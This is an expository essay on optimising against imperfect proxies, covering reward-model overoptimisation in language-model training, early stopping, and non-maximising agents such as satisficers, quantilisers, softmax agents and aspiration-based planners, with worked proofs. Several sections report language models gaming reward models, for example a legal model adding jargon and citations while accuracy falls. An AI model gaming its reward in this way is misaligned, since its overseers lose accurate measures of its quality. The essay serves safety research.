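Suppose the true weights are 3 and 6 and the estimates are 0.2 and 1.2. The agent spends one seventh of the budget on the first good when it should spend a third, and the household loses 1.03. With no estimates and an equal split, the household would have lost only 0.51. If the agent's estimate for a good approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, because the household gets almost none of something it values.

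Heitzig and Dima also estimate the average loss. They draw the logarithms of the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation η, and the logarithms of the errors ĉⱼ/cⱼ from one with standard deviation σ. For a large number of goods k, the average loss is roughly

k (σ²/2) e^(η²/2),

so doubling σ quadruples it.

An agent that maximises estimated utility may fall short of the true optimum and still have made the best choice it could. One simulation tested this by ranking 1,000 spending plans from lowest to highest estimated utility and averaging the true utility at each rank over many households. When the estimation error, σ, was 1, true utility rose all the way up the ranking, so the agent did best by taking its top plan. When σ was 3, true utility rose until about the 950th plan and then fell sharply. Quantilisers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options, are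 meant for cases like this. But σ = 3 is a very large error, because an estimate that is off by one standard deviation is wrong by a factor of 20.

In the other model, a person ranks example states of the world and the agent tries to work out the utility function behind the ranking. A state x has d coordinates between −1 and 1, and true utility is

u(x) = f(x) (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²)…(1 − x_d²),

where f is a polynomial. The person's judgement of each example contains some random error. The agent looks for a polynomial with small coefficients that reproduces the ranking, with a gap of at least 1 between a preferred state and the one below it.

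Heitzig and Dima simulated this 100 times with five coordinates and 20 ranked examples, and each time compared true and estimated utility on 1,000 new states. The state that the agent rated highest was truly among the best 100 in about a quarter of the runs, but among the worst 200 in another quarter. They note that a random choice would be in the worst 200 only a fifth of the time. With 100 runs, that difference could easily be chance. The task was also extremely hard, because the agent had to infer the 1,024 coefficients of a polynomial of degree 3 in each of five variables from 20 examples. The simulation is better evidence that maximising a poor guess is risky than that it is worse than choosing at random.

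### Measured overoptimisation

Engineers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers. The engineers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model's score is a proxy for the true quality of an answer, and *overoptimisation* means raising that score so far that true quality falls.

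The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used one large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its preferences and optimised against those, while also recording the gold score. They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

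The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised language model. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form using values of n up to 1,000, then checked that it still made accurate predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimising against them did less harm.

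*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the decline in gold-model scores mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may go on favouring length beyond the point where it helps. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment does not measure the error this introduces.

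The same pattern appears in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. One practical way to change the proxy along the way is to retrain the reward model on new human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

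In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score rose with the proxy to 31.2 per cent at around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, even as the proxy climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training a legal-reasoning model raised the proxy but cut accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered 42 correctly at step 15 of 476, 37 at step 30 and 28 at step 45. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so accuracy began to fall when the model had barely changed, as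 with the square-root agent that starts beyond the peak.

### Stopping early

Because true reward rises and then falls, a simple remedy is to stop near the peak. Engineers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its original version. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like early stopping. The penalised model stopped sooner, but at any given distance from the original it had no more true reward than an unpenalised one. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

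How far it is worth going depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

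√min(log M, K).

If K is much smaller than log M, the engineer misses gains that the data would support. If K is much larger, the extra optimisation can't add anything and risks doing harm. Squaring M doubles log M, so an engineer who wants to optimise twice as far needs M² comparisons instead of M.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward grew with √log M as predicted, although for the smallest reward models they could not statistically distinguish this from growth with log M. They found each peak by looking at the true reward, which engineers outside the laboratory usually can't do.

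*Critical-State RL* (2026) uses a toy model to suggest that the proxy alone can sometimes be enough to decide when to stop training. As training increases a parameter θ, the proxy is 1 − e^−θ, and true reward is the proxy minus 0.15θ. The proxy rises more and more slowly, and true reward peaks when the proxy's slope has fallen to 0.15. In simulations with noisy measurements, average true reward was 0.560 when training stopped once true reward no longer improved, 0.547 when it stopped once the proxy no longer improved noticeably, and 0.449 when it continued to step 60. So an agent that settles for most of the available improvement can avoid most of the harm without seeing true reward. This works because the proxy levels off. In the square-root example, m never levels off, and the same rule would take the agent to 10.

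Neth considers a rule for people who can't measure true utility but can tell whether things are getting better or worse. Under the rule, they stop the agent as soon as things get worse. This doesn't guarantee an overall gain, because things may get worse immediately. People may also notice too late if the harm is delayed, or blame the agent for a decline that has another cause. The rule also works only if the agent lets them switch it off.

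The rule can also stop an agent too soon. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for some ways of selecting answers, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. It can follow the familiar rise and fall, but it can also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then recover. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists the same four patterns. In the last one, an agent that stops when true reward first falls misses the recovery.

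### When stopping short only loses value

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest case in which overoptimisation can't happen, where the proxy equals true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so the option with the highest proxy score is always the best one. The same holds for any proxy that ranks options in the same order as true reward.

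Maximising a proxy can be harmless even if the proxy omits something valuable. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y, where neither x nor y can be negative and their sum can be at most 5. Maximising y gives a true utility of 10, the highest possible, while an agent that stops at y = 4 gets at most 9. Ignoring x does no harm here because a unit of resources always adds more true utility when it goes to y.

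Random error needn't cause a decline either. Suppose the proxy is true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point on the proxy then adds

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true reward on average, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, the agent gets half of what the proxy promises. The top-scoring option will probably disappoint, but on average it is still the best choice.

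This depends on the noise being well behaved. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is exact except that one option in a thousand, regardless of its true reward, gets 100 extra points by mistake. Choosing the top-scoring option out of 10 gives an average true reward of about 1.5, and out of 100 about 2.3. Out of 1,000 it gives only about 1.4, because a set that large will probably contain a mistake, and the agent will choose it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further, arguing that under strong optimisation, harmful divergence between proxy and utility is plausibly the default. The cases without harm don't refute this, since they all require a favourable relation between the proxy and true value that a designer may be unable to check.

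An agent can partly protect itself by allowing for its own errors. If its beliefs about those errors are correct, the option with the highest *expected* true reward is by definition the best choice on average, so settling for a lower expected reward can only lose value on average. Heitzig and Dima accept that a shopping agent with correct beliefs about η and σ would probably not do worse by taking its top plan. Critics of a ban on maximising can therefore blame the harm on the mismatch between the agent's goal and people's values instead of on maximisation.

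In the square-root example, suppose the agent thinks that u matters with probability p and is worthless with probability 1 − p. It then maximises √m + p√u, and the best choice is m = 10/(1 + p²). With p = 0.5 it chooses m = 8, and with p = 0.1 about 9.9. It chooses 10 only if p = 0 or if nobody thought to include u.

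## Where do satisficers, quantilisers and softmax agents fall?

An engineer who doesn't fully trust a proxy can build an agent that favours high scores without always taking the highest. Satisficers, quantilisers and softmax agents do this in different ways. To compare them, suppose there are ten actions, one for each score from 1 to 10.

| Agent | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Maximiser | Always 10 |
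| Satisficer with a threshold of 7 | Any action from 7 to 10 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.2 | 9 or 10, each half the time |
| Softmax agent with β = 0.5 | 10 with probability 0.40, 9 with 0.24, 8 with 0.15, and so on down to 1 with 0.004 |

### Satisficers

The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in 1956. Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi (2023), in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, summarise it as searching the available options until finding one that meets a threshold for being good enough. They consider this reasonable when nobody can work out the best option, or when the best option is undesirable.

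A satisficer that examines the ten actions in random order and takes the first one scoring at least 7 looks at 2.2 actions on average. A maximiser that doesn't know the highest possible score has to look at all ten. The satisficer takes each of the top four equally often, so its average score is 8.5.

Satisficing can also make cooperation possible. In a game that Rajasekaran and colleagues describe (the numbers here are illustrative), the first player can end the game at once and take 10 points, or pass the turn to the second player. The second player can then collect 1 point per round for as long as she likes, or end the game and give the first player 320. Points lose half their value with each round. If the second player maximises, she never ends the game, because another round always adds a little. The first player therefore takes the 10 points, and the second gets nothing. If she is satisfied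 with 0.85 points, she can stop after three rounds with 0.875, and the first player's 320 points are still worth 20, which is more than the 10 he would get by ending the game at once.

An agent with a single threshold ignores most differences between outcomes. Rajasekaran and colleagues therefore study agents with several thresholds that try to meet as many of their thresholds as they can. They describe this as an approximation of optimisation. On the menu, an agent with thresholds of 7 and 9 takes 9 or 10. If we add thresholds of 8 and 10, it always takes 10, as the maximiser does.

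A satisficer can also turn back into a maximiser when the scores are uncertain. If the agent can't be sure that any action will reach 7, it might choose the action most likely to do so. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has pressed the objection that such an agent is a maximiser again. Its objective function is

f(a) = the probability that action a scores at least 7.

When the scores are certain, f is 1 for the top four actions and 0 for the rest, so the agent can still take any of the four. But if their chances of reaching 7 are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, the agent must take the last. Such an agent, if told to make a million paperclips, could always count them again to become slightly more certain that it had made enough.

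Maximising the chance of reaching a threshold can differ greatly from ordinary satisficing. Suppose the delivery robot maximises its chance of delivering at least six parcels. It has to drive fast in both rounds, which succeeds half the time and delivers 4.5 parcels on average, so it gives up a policy that always delivers five.

The objection applies only to satisficers that maximise their chance of success. A designer can also set a threshold for that chance, say 0.95, and the agent can then take any of the last three actions. Alternatively, the designer can set the threshold for the expected score. A robot that needs an expected total of at least four parcels can then use any of its four policies. Heitzig develops this answer with aspirations.

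The satisficer's indifference among the actions that pass is harder to deal with. Suppose action 10 is to build a maximiser and let it do the job. The satisficer has no reason to reject this, and will do it a quarter of the time if it searches in random order. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, acknowledges in *New paper* (2015) that maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice.

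### Quantilisers

That article announced the quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed to make satisficing precise. A quantiliser needs a base distribution, which gives each action a probability before anyone considers its score. This could be how likely a person is to take the action. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of them at random. On the menu, every action has a base probability of 0.1, so with q = 0.2 only 9 and 10 remain.

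With q = 0.4, the quantiliser behaves exactly like the satisficer that searches in random order. But if we double every score, the satisficer accepts seven actions instead of four, because its threshold is still 7, while the quantiliser still picks from the same top four.

Taylor proved that a quantiliser's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. For actions in the top fraction, Q(a) = γ(a)/q, because the quantiliser keeps their relative probabilities and scales them up to a total of 1. For actions below the cut-off, Q(a) = 0, and an action that straddles it gets a probability in between. In every case,

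Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of action a. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a),

which is the bound. The proof doesn't use the scores, and the designer doesn't need to know the costs, only that none of them is negative.

Suppose the base distribution makes a million actions equally likely, and the highest-scoring action does a million units of damage while the others do none. The expected damage is 1 unit for the base distribution, 100 for a quantiliser with q = 0.01, and the full million for a maximiser. The bound also limits how often the agent builds a maximiser. If people would build one once in a million decisions, the same quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000.

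No rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than a quantiliser. Suppose a rule picks some action a with probability above γ(a)/q. If that action is the only costly one, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base cost. A rule that keeps the guarantee for all possible costs must therefore pick each action a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Under that limit, the best rule gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it can, working down until the total reaches 1, as a quantiliser does.

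Best-of-n sampling from the base distribution has a similar guarantee. It can only take an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing action a is at most nγ(a), so its expected cost is at most n times the base cost. With n = 5, this bound is the same as the quantiliser's at q = 0.2. Best-of-5 does no better than that quantiliser on the menu, as the optimality result implies, averaging 8.8 compared with 9.5.

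A quantiliser therefore has the highest expected score of all the rules that respect the limit. It doesn't have to search through those rules, because ranking the actions and drawing one is enough. In the terms used earlier, it is an as-if maximiser of the constrained problem, but it does not maximise the score itself.

### When the bound fails to protect

The bound limits a quantiliser's expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution, so it offers little protection if ordinary actions are already dangerous. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm can be up to a hundred times the base distribution's.

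Ordinary actions can also have large hidden benefits, which the bound ignores. Suppose that on the menu, actions 1 and 2 each do 100 units of hidden good and actions 9 and 10 each do 100 units of hidden harm. Someone who picks at random does as much good as harm on average. The expected harm under this base distribution, ignoring the good, is 20 units, so the bound for a quantiliser with q = 0.2 is five times that, or 100. That quantiliser always picks action 9 or 10, so it always does 100 units of harm and still stays within the bound.

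Carey (2019), in *when to use quantilization*, asks which agent has the best guaranteed result once we add the hidden effects to the score. If the hidden effects are all losses, and the base distribution loses at most k on average, the quantiliser is guaranteed its expected score minus k/q. With k = 0.2, the guarantees on the menu are:

| Agent | Expected score | Largest expected loss | Guarantee |
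|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.2 | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Random choice (q = 1) | 5.5 | 0.2 | 5.3 |

The maximiser does fairly well here because there are only ten actions. With a million equally likely actions and the same k, the maximiser could lose 200,000. With the original ten actions and a k of 5, random choice has the best guarantee, at 0.5.

Carey also considers other assumptions about the hidden effects. If no action can have a hidden loss above some small amount, the agent might as well maximise. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution guarantees anything. Carey thinks this last case is the right model for a fully general autonomous task, since even ordinary actions could have large effects far in the future. In 2019, Carey still considered it an open question whether quantilisation suits any realistic and important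 task.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If the agent quantilises twice with q = 0.2, it takes 10 both times with probability 0.25, compared with 0.01 under the base distribution. A harm that requires both choices is therefore 25 times as likely, and over ten rounds the factor can reach almost ten million. Taylor's example is a system that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and later runs them as a program. A system that controlled every choice could write any program, even though each choice is at most twice as likely as in a coin toss.

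The agent can restore the bound by quantilising whole plans. With two rounds there are 100 possible pairs of actions, and the agent picks from the best 20, so no pair is more than five times as likely as under the base distribution. But its average total falls from 19 to 16.75. For a long plan, the agent would also have to rank an enormous number of sequences.

### Grading the outcomes in bits

Maximising and choosing at random are two ends of a scale, and one way to place other agents between them is to ask how unusual their results are. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Dividing by the total number of outcomes gives a share, and

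optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

Only one of the ten actions is as good as action 10, so taking it counts as log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Two actions are at least as good as 9, so taking action 9 counts as 2.3 bits. Action 7 counts as 1.3 bits and action 1 as zero. On average, the maximiser scores 3.3 bits, the quantiliser 2.8, the softmax agent 2.3 and the satisficer that searches in random order 2.2. An agent that picks at random averages 1.1.

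The measure applies to outcomes and doesn't show what the agent was aiming at, since random choice produces the same 3.3 bits as maximising one time in ten. Yudkowsky treats a highly optimised outcome as strong evidence that an optimiser produced it. A commenter objected that this depends on what kind of optimiser we expect. If any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against one, even though chance alone would do that well only about once in a thousand attempts.

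The number of bits also depends on what we count as a possible outcome. If we add 990 actions that score 0, taking action 10 counts as 10 bits instead of 3.3, although the maximiser hasn't changed. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, makes this choice explicit by starting from a default distribution of outcomes, such as what we would expect if the agent did nothing. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. If action 10 scored 10,000, taking it would still count as 3.3 bits, even though an agent with a faulty proxy might do far more harm by pursuing such a score.

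Someone also has to decide whose preferences rank the outcomes. Any string of coin tosses looks highly optimised if we suppose somebody wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky therefore recommends treating a system as an optimiser only if doing so shortens the description of what it will do. For example, it is simpler to say that a coin always lands heads than to say that it has a goal of landing heads.

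### Softmax agents

A softmax agent takes action a with probability

S(a) = e^(βs(a)) / Z,

where s(a) is the score and Z is the sum of e^(βs(a)) over all the actions. On the menu, each extra point multiplies an action's probability by e^β, which is about 1.65 when β = 0.5.

This agent does not maximise the score, but its choice of probabilities exactly maximises another function. For any set of probabilities P, let H(P) = −Σ P(a) ln P(a) be its entropy. The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum of ln N if it chooses uniformly among N actions. The softmax probabilities maximise

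F(P) = Σ P(a)s(a) + H(P)/β,

the expected score plus the entropy divided by β.

To prove this, take logarithms in the formula for S(a) and rearrange to get s(a) = (ln S(a) + ln Z)/β. Substituting this into F gives

F(P) = (ln Z)/β − (1/β) Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/S(a)].

The first term doesn't depend on P. The sum in the second is the KL divergence of P from S. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 implies

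Σ P(a) ln[S(a)/P(a)] ≤ Σ P(a)[S(a)/P(a) − 1] ≤ 0,

and it is zero only if P and S are the same. So F is largest when P = S, and no other set of probabilities does as well.

The agents come out in a different order depending on which function we use to judge them:

| Agent | Expected score | Expected score plus entropy/β, for β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | 10.00 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.2 | 9.5 | 10.89 |
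| Softmax agent, β = 0.5 | 8.53 | 11.85 |
| Satisficer, random order | 8.5 | 11.27 |
| Random choice | 5.5 | 10.11 |

By the second measure, the maximiser does worse than an agent that picks at random. Whether an agent optimises therefore depends on which function is meant. The softmax agent, for example, maximises F exactly but only favours high values of s.

How the agent arrives at its probabilities matters too. A program that computes the exponentials and draws an action never searches for the maximum of F, so it is only an as-if maximiser. If an engineer instead adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent on F until they stop changing, the result is the same, but the gradient ascent does search for the maximum.

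The identity also shows how a softmax agent can approximately maximise the score. Always taking the best action has zero entropy, so its F equals the top score. The softmax agent's F is at least as large, so its expected score falls short of the top score by at most H/β, which is at most (ln N)/β. With ten actions, β = 24 guarantees an expected score within 0.1 of the maximum. A designer who chooses β to get this guarantee is aiming at an approximate maximum in the sense of Heitzig's footnote, even though β is finite.

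Softmax agents are also more sensitive than quantilisers to mistaken scores. On the original menu, the softmax agent with β = 0.5 is more cautious than the quantiliser with q = 0.2, with a 40 per cent chance of taking action 10 compared with 50 per cent. If a mistake raises that action's score to 100, the softmax agent takes it almost every time, while the quantiliser still takes it only half the time.

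### Training with a reference model

The KL penalty that engineers use to keep a language model close to its original version leads to almost the same formula. Let M(a) be the probability that the original, or reference, model gives answer a, and let r(a) be the reward for that answer. Training tries to maximise

Σ P(a)r(a) − λ × (KL divergence of P from M),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. By the same argument as before, the maximum is at

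P(a) ∝ M(a)e^(r(a)/λ).

If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, this is an ordinary softmax with β = 1/λ.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent of the time, and that A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. With λ = 0.5, fully successful training would raise the probability of B to 45 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without the penalty. The resulting model would maximise penalised reward but not reward. Someone who claims that training optimises the model's reward and someone who denies it may therefore have different functions in mind.

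The penalty has this effect only if it applies to the whole set of probabilities. Carey warns that an agent still tends to settle on a single action if it maximises a score that penalises each action separately, based on the logarithm of its base probability. In the example, an agent that maximises the reward plus λ ln M(a) always gives A when λ = 0.5 and always gives B when λ = 0.4. With the KL penalty, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the probability of B only from 45 to 58 per cent. The results differ because the KL divergence includes the entropy of P, while the penalty on single actions does not.

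### Heitzig and Potham's soft maximiser

Heitzig's later work with Ram Potham uses a rule of this family. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the robot takes action a with probability

π(a) ∝ (−Q(a))^(−β),

where Q(a) is the expected long-term human power after action a, on a scale where all values are negative and values closer to zero are better. Suppose two actions have values of −1 and −2, and β = 2. Their weights are 1 and 2^(−2) = 1/4, so the robot takes the better action with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2.

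Doubling both values doesn't change these probabilities. With an ordinary softmax, doubling them would raise the probability of the better action from 0.88 to 0.98. Heitzig and Potham chose a power law so that the robot would behave the same way if people's chances of reaching every goal fell by the same factor.

Always taking the best action would also meet this requirement, so the requirement isn't a reason to avoid maximising. A finite β guards against flaws in the metric and also lets the robot explore and improve its model of the world.

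In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham measure the value of each action in bits and use the weights 2^(βQ′), where Q′ = −log₂(−Q). The two actions in the example now have values 0 and −1, and again have weights 1 and 1/4. The power law on the old scale is therefore a softmax on the new one, so the identity applies. With entropy also measured in bits, the robot exactly maximises expected power plus entropy divided by β. In the example this sum is 0.16, compared with 0 for either always taking the better action or tossing a coin.

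The 2025 paper includes a small experiment in which a locked door stands between a person and part of a grid. β rose from 1 to 5 during training. At β = 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action as an alternative worth one bit less. In all five runs the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This suggests that a soft maximiser can still be useful. The experiment doesn't test whether softness prevents harm, because all the runs ended with the same β and the metric had no known flaw for the robot to exploit.

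Whether this robot obeys Heitzig's first law, the ban on optimising, again depends on which function is meant. If the metric is human power, the robot with β = 2 seems to comply, since it knowingly takes the worse action a fifth of the time. Its compliance is harder to defend as β grows. With two actions, its choice falls short of the best one by at most 0.2 bits on average when β = 5, and by at most 0.01 bits when β = 100.

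If the metric is the sum of power and entropy/β, the robot is at the exact maximum for every β. Read literally, the law includes this metric, since it covers "any metric". Heitzig could reply that the robot only behaves as if it were maximising this sum, because it applies a formula without searching. SatisfIA's narrower rule permits maximising entropy but not a function of the state of the world, such as human power, and it doesn't address a sum of the two.

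The 2026 paper also mentions using human power as a constraint, for example by requiring that it never fall below its starting level. That would treat power the way a satisficer treats its objective. But the robot would then optimise some other quantity within the constraint, which the first law also forbids. Heitzig and Potham don't pursue the idea, and they note that there might be no available action that meets the constraint.

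For large problems, the 2025 paper describes two ways to train the robot. In one, the robot learns the value of each action and then applies the softmax formula. In the other, engineers train a neural network to choose high-value actions, with a bonus for entropy. If both methods worked perfectly, the two robots could behave almost identically. But Heitzig's objection also covers learning algorithms that maximise, so the first robot could obey the law, at least for moderate β, while the second would break it.

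## How can an agent fulfil a goal without maximising?

An agent can fulfil a goal without maximising anything if the goal specifies which results are acceptable. Heitzig's project calls such a goal an aspiration. SatisfIA gives the example of a powerful system that manages the climate. Its task would be to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP, instead of maximising some complicated function of temperature and GDP.

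A satisficer stops searching once its objective function reaches a set level, but it still prefers higher values, so the maximum would satisfy it too. An aspiration can exclude the maximum. In the climate example, the temperature range does this, but the condition on GDP doesn't, because it sets only a lower limit.

### The project's working hypotheses

SatisfIA asks readers to accept six hypotheses for the sake of argument:

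- Nobody should allow an agent to maximise a function of the state or trajectory of the world.
- Designers must write the decision algorithm themselves, so that it can't emerge from training.
- Design should start with planning, on the assumption that the agent already has a good enough model of the world, and turn to learning later.
- Some useful safety criteria hardly depend on human values, such as how much an action changes the environment.
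- Designers can and should guarantee some aspects of the agent's performance and behaviour.
- Algorithms should remain practical in large problems, ideally by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

The requirement to write the decision algorithm by hand is the most restrictive in practice. It rules out any agent whose whole policy is a single trained network, including a language model that chooses actions directly.

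### The algorithm for one metric

Suppose the agent's world model is a Markov decision process without rewards, in which every episode ends and no state occurs twice. Each step changes the metric by some amount, which may be negative, and the total is the sum of these changes. The aspiration is a number that the expected total should equal. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a range for every state and every action, from the lowest to the highest expected total that any policy could still achieve from there. It works backwards from the end of the episode. An action's highest total is the average, over the states it may lead to, of the immediate change plus that state's highest total. A state's highest total is the largest among its actions. The lowest totals follow in the same way.
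2. It gives each available action an aspiration of its own. If the current aspiration lies within the action's range, the action keeps it. Otherwise the action gets the nearest end of its range.
3. It chooses one action whose aspiration is at or below the current one and one whose aspiration is at or above it.
4. It picks one of these two at random, with probabilities that make their aspirations average out to the current one.
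5. It takes the action, observes the new state, and passes the aspiration on. The new aspiration has the same relative position in the new state's range as the action's aspiration had in the action's range.

Suppose the aspiration is 5 and two actions have expected totals of exactly 2 and 10. The agent mixes them by taking the action worth 10 with probability (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 3/8 and the other with probability 5/8, so its expected total is 5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 10 = 5.

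Suppose an action changes nothing immediately but is equally likely to lead to a state with the range [0, 4] or one with the range [4, 12]. The action's own range is then [2, 8]. An aspiration of 5 is halfway up that range, so the agent passes on an aspiration halfway up the range of the state it reaches. That is 2 in the first state and 8 in the second, which average to the original 5.

If an agent updates its aspiration by subtracting what it has already received, its average total can miss the original aspiration. Suppose the aspiration is 10 and the only available action yields 15 or 1 with equal chance. After a 15 the episode ends, so the agent can't lower its total. After a 1 it can collect up to 9 more. An agent that subtracts aims for all 9 and ends with 10, so its average over both outcomes is 12.5. An agent that uses relative positions allows in advance for the chance of a 15. The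 action's expected total can range from 8 to 12.5, and 10 is four ninths of the way up that range. After a 1, the agent therefore aims for four ninths of the 9 still available, which is 4. This brings its total to 5, and the average of 15 and 5 is 10.

The delivery robot can use the same method. In each of two rounds, it either drives slowly and delivers two parcels, or drives fast and delivers three, but with an even chance of emptying its battery. Suppose its aspiration is an expected total of 4.2 parcels. If it starts slowly, its expected total can be anything from 4 to 5, and if it starts fast, anything from 4 to 4.5. Both ranges include 4.2, so the robot may start either way.

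If the agent starts slowly, 4.2 is a fifth of the way up the range of expected totals it can reach, so it aims for 2.2 in the second round and drives fast with probability 0.2. If it starts fast, 4.2 is two fifths of the way up the range. It then aims for 2.4 if the battery is charged, driving fast with probability 0.4, and for 0 if the battery is empty. Its expected total after a fast start is therefore 3 + ½ × 2.4 = 4.2.

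### Proof of the guarantee

If the world model is correct and the initial aspiration lies within the initial state's range, the expected total equals the aspiration. No policy can meet an aspiration outside that range.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. At the end, no further change is possible, so the range contains only 0, the aspiration is 0, and the agent meets it. For any earlier state s, assume that the agent meets its aspiration in every state that can follow. Let low and high stand for the ends of a range, and let x be the aspiration of action a. If x is a fraction λ of the way up the action's range, then

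x = (1 − λ) low(s, a) + λ high(s, a).

Each next state s′ gets the aspiration (1 − λ) low(s′) + λ high(s′), which the agent meets by assumption. If P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′ and δ is the immediate change, the expected total after action a is

Σ P(s′)[δ + (1 − λ) low(s′) + λ high(s′)]
= (1 − λ) Σ P(s′)[δ + low(s′)] + λ Σ P(s′)[δ + high(s′)]
= (1 − λ) low(s, a) + λ high(s, a) = x.

So the agent meets the aspiration of whichever action it takes. Since step 4 makes these aspirations average out to the current one, the agent also meets the current aspiration.

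Step 3 always finds two suitable actions. The range of the action that allows the state's lowest total starts at or below the current aspiration, so that action's aspiration can't be higher than the current one. Similarly, the aspiration of the action that allows the state's highest total can't be lower than the current one.

### Using the freedom

This guarantee doesn't make the agent safe. An agent can meet any feasible aspiration by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising the metric for the whole episode. If its task were to restore the pre-industrial average temperature, it might randomly cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. Safety therefore depends on which two actions the agent chooses in step 3.

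An agent that doesn't maximise can usually choose between many policies. Often only one policy maximises a given function, but many have an expected total of, say, 4.2, and even more have one between 4.1 and 4.3. The algorithm also works for such intervals, as long as no action's interval is wider than the current one, because any mixture of actions then stays inside the current interval. The project team hopes to use this freedom to make agents behave more safely.

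A good criterion for choosing actions is hard to write. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can gain or lose up to six a day. Heitzig's team tried two simple rules for avoiding extreme actions. One favours actions whose aspiration is near the middle of their range, and an agent that follows it strictly collects 6, 6 and 2 apples on the first three days and then stops. The other favours small daily changes, and an agent that follows it strictly does nothing for four days and then collects 2, 6 and 6. Both agents take the most extreme action available on two days, because neither rule involves looking ahead.

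Better rules might look further ahead, but the team expects any list of safety criteria to leave something out. Minimising the combined criterion would then still mean optimising a misspecified objective. The team therefore recommends a *softmin* choice, which is random like a softmax choice but favours actions with low losses. Much as with quantilisers, the team's reason for choosing randomly is that a random action among the adequate ones is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

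But too much randomness makes the total less predictable. Suppose an agent can buy up to one apple on each of two days and aspires to one apple in total. Under step 2, its aspiration stays at one whether or not it buys an apple on the first day, so it always ends with one apple. If it instead moved the aspiration to the same relative position in each action's range, it would toss a coin on both days and end with either no apples or two half the time.

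### Several metrics

Simon Dima, Simon Fischer, Heitzig and Joss Oliver extend the method to d metrics in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The aspiration is now a convex set of acceptable expected totals, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. For example, an agent that should buy ten apples and oranges in total, at no more than one euro each, has the aspiration

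{(o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10},

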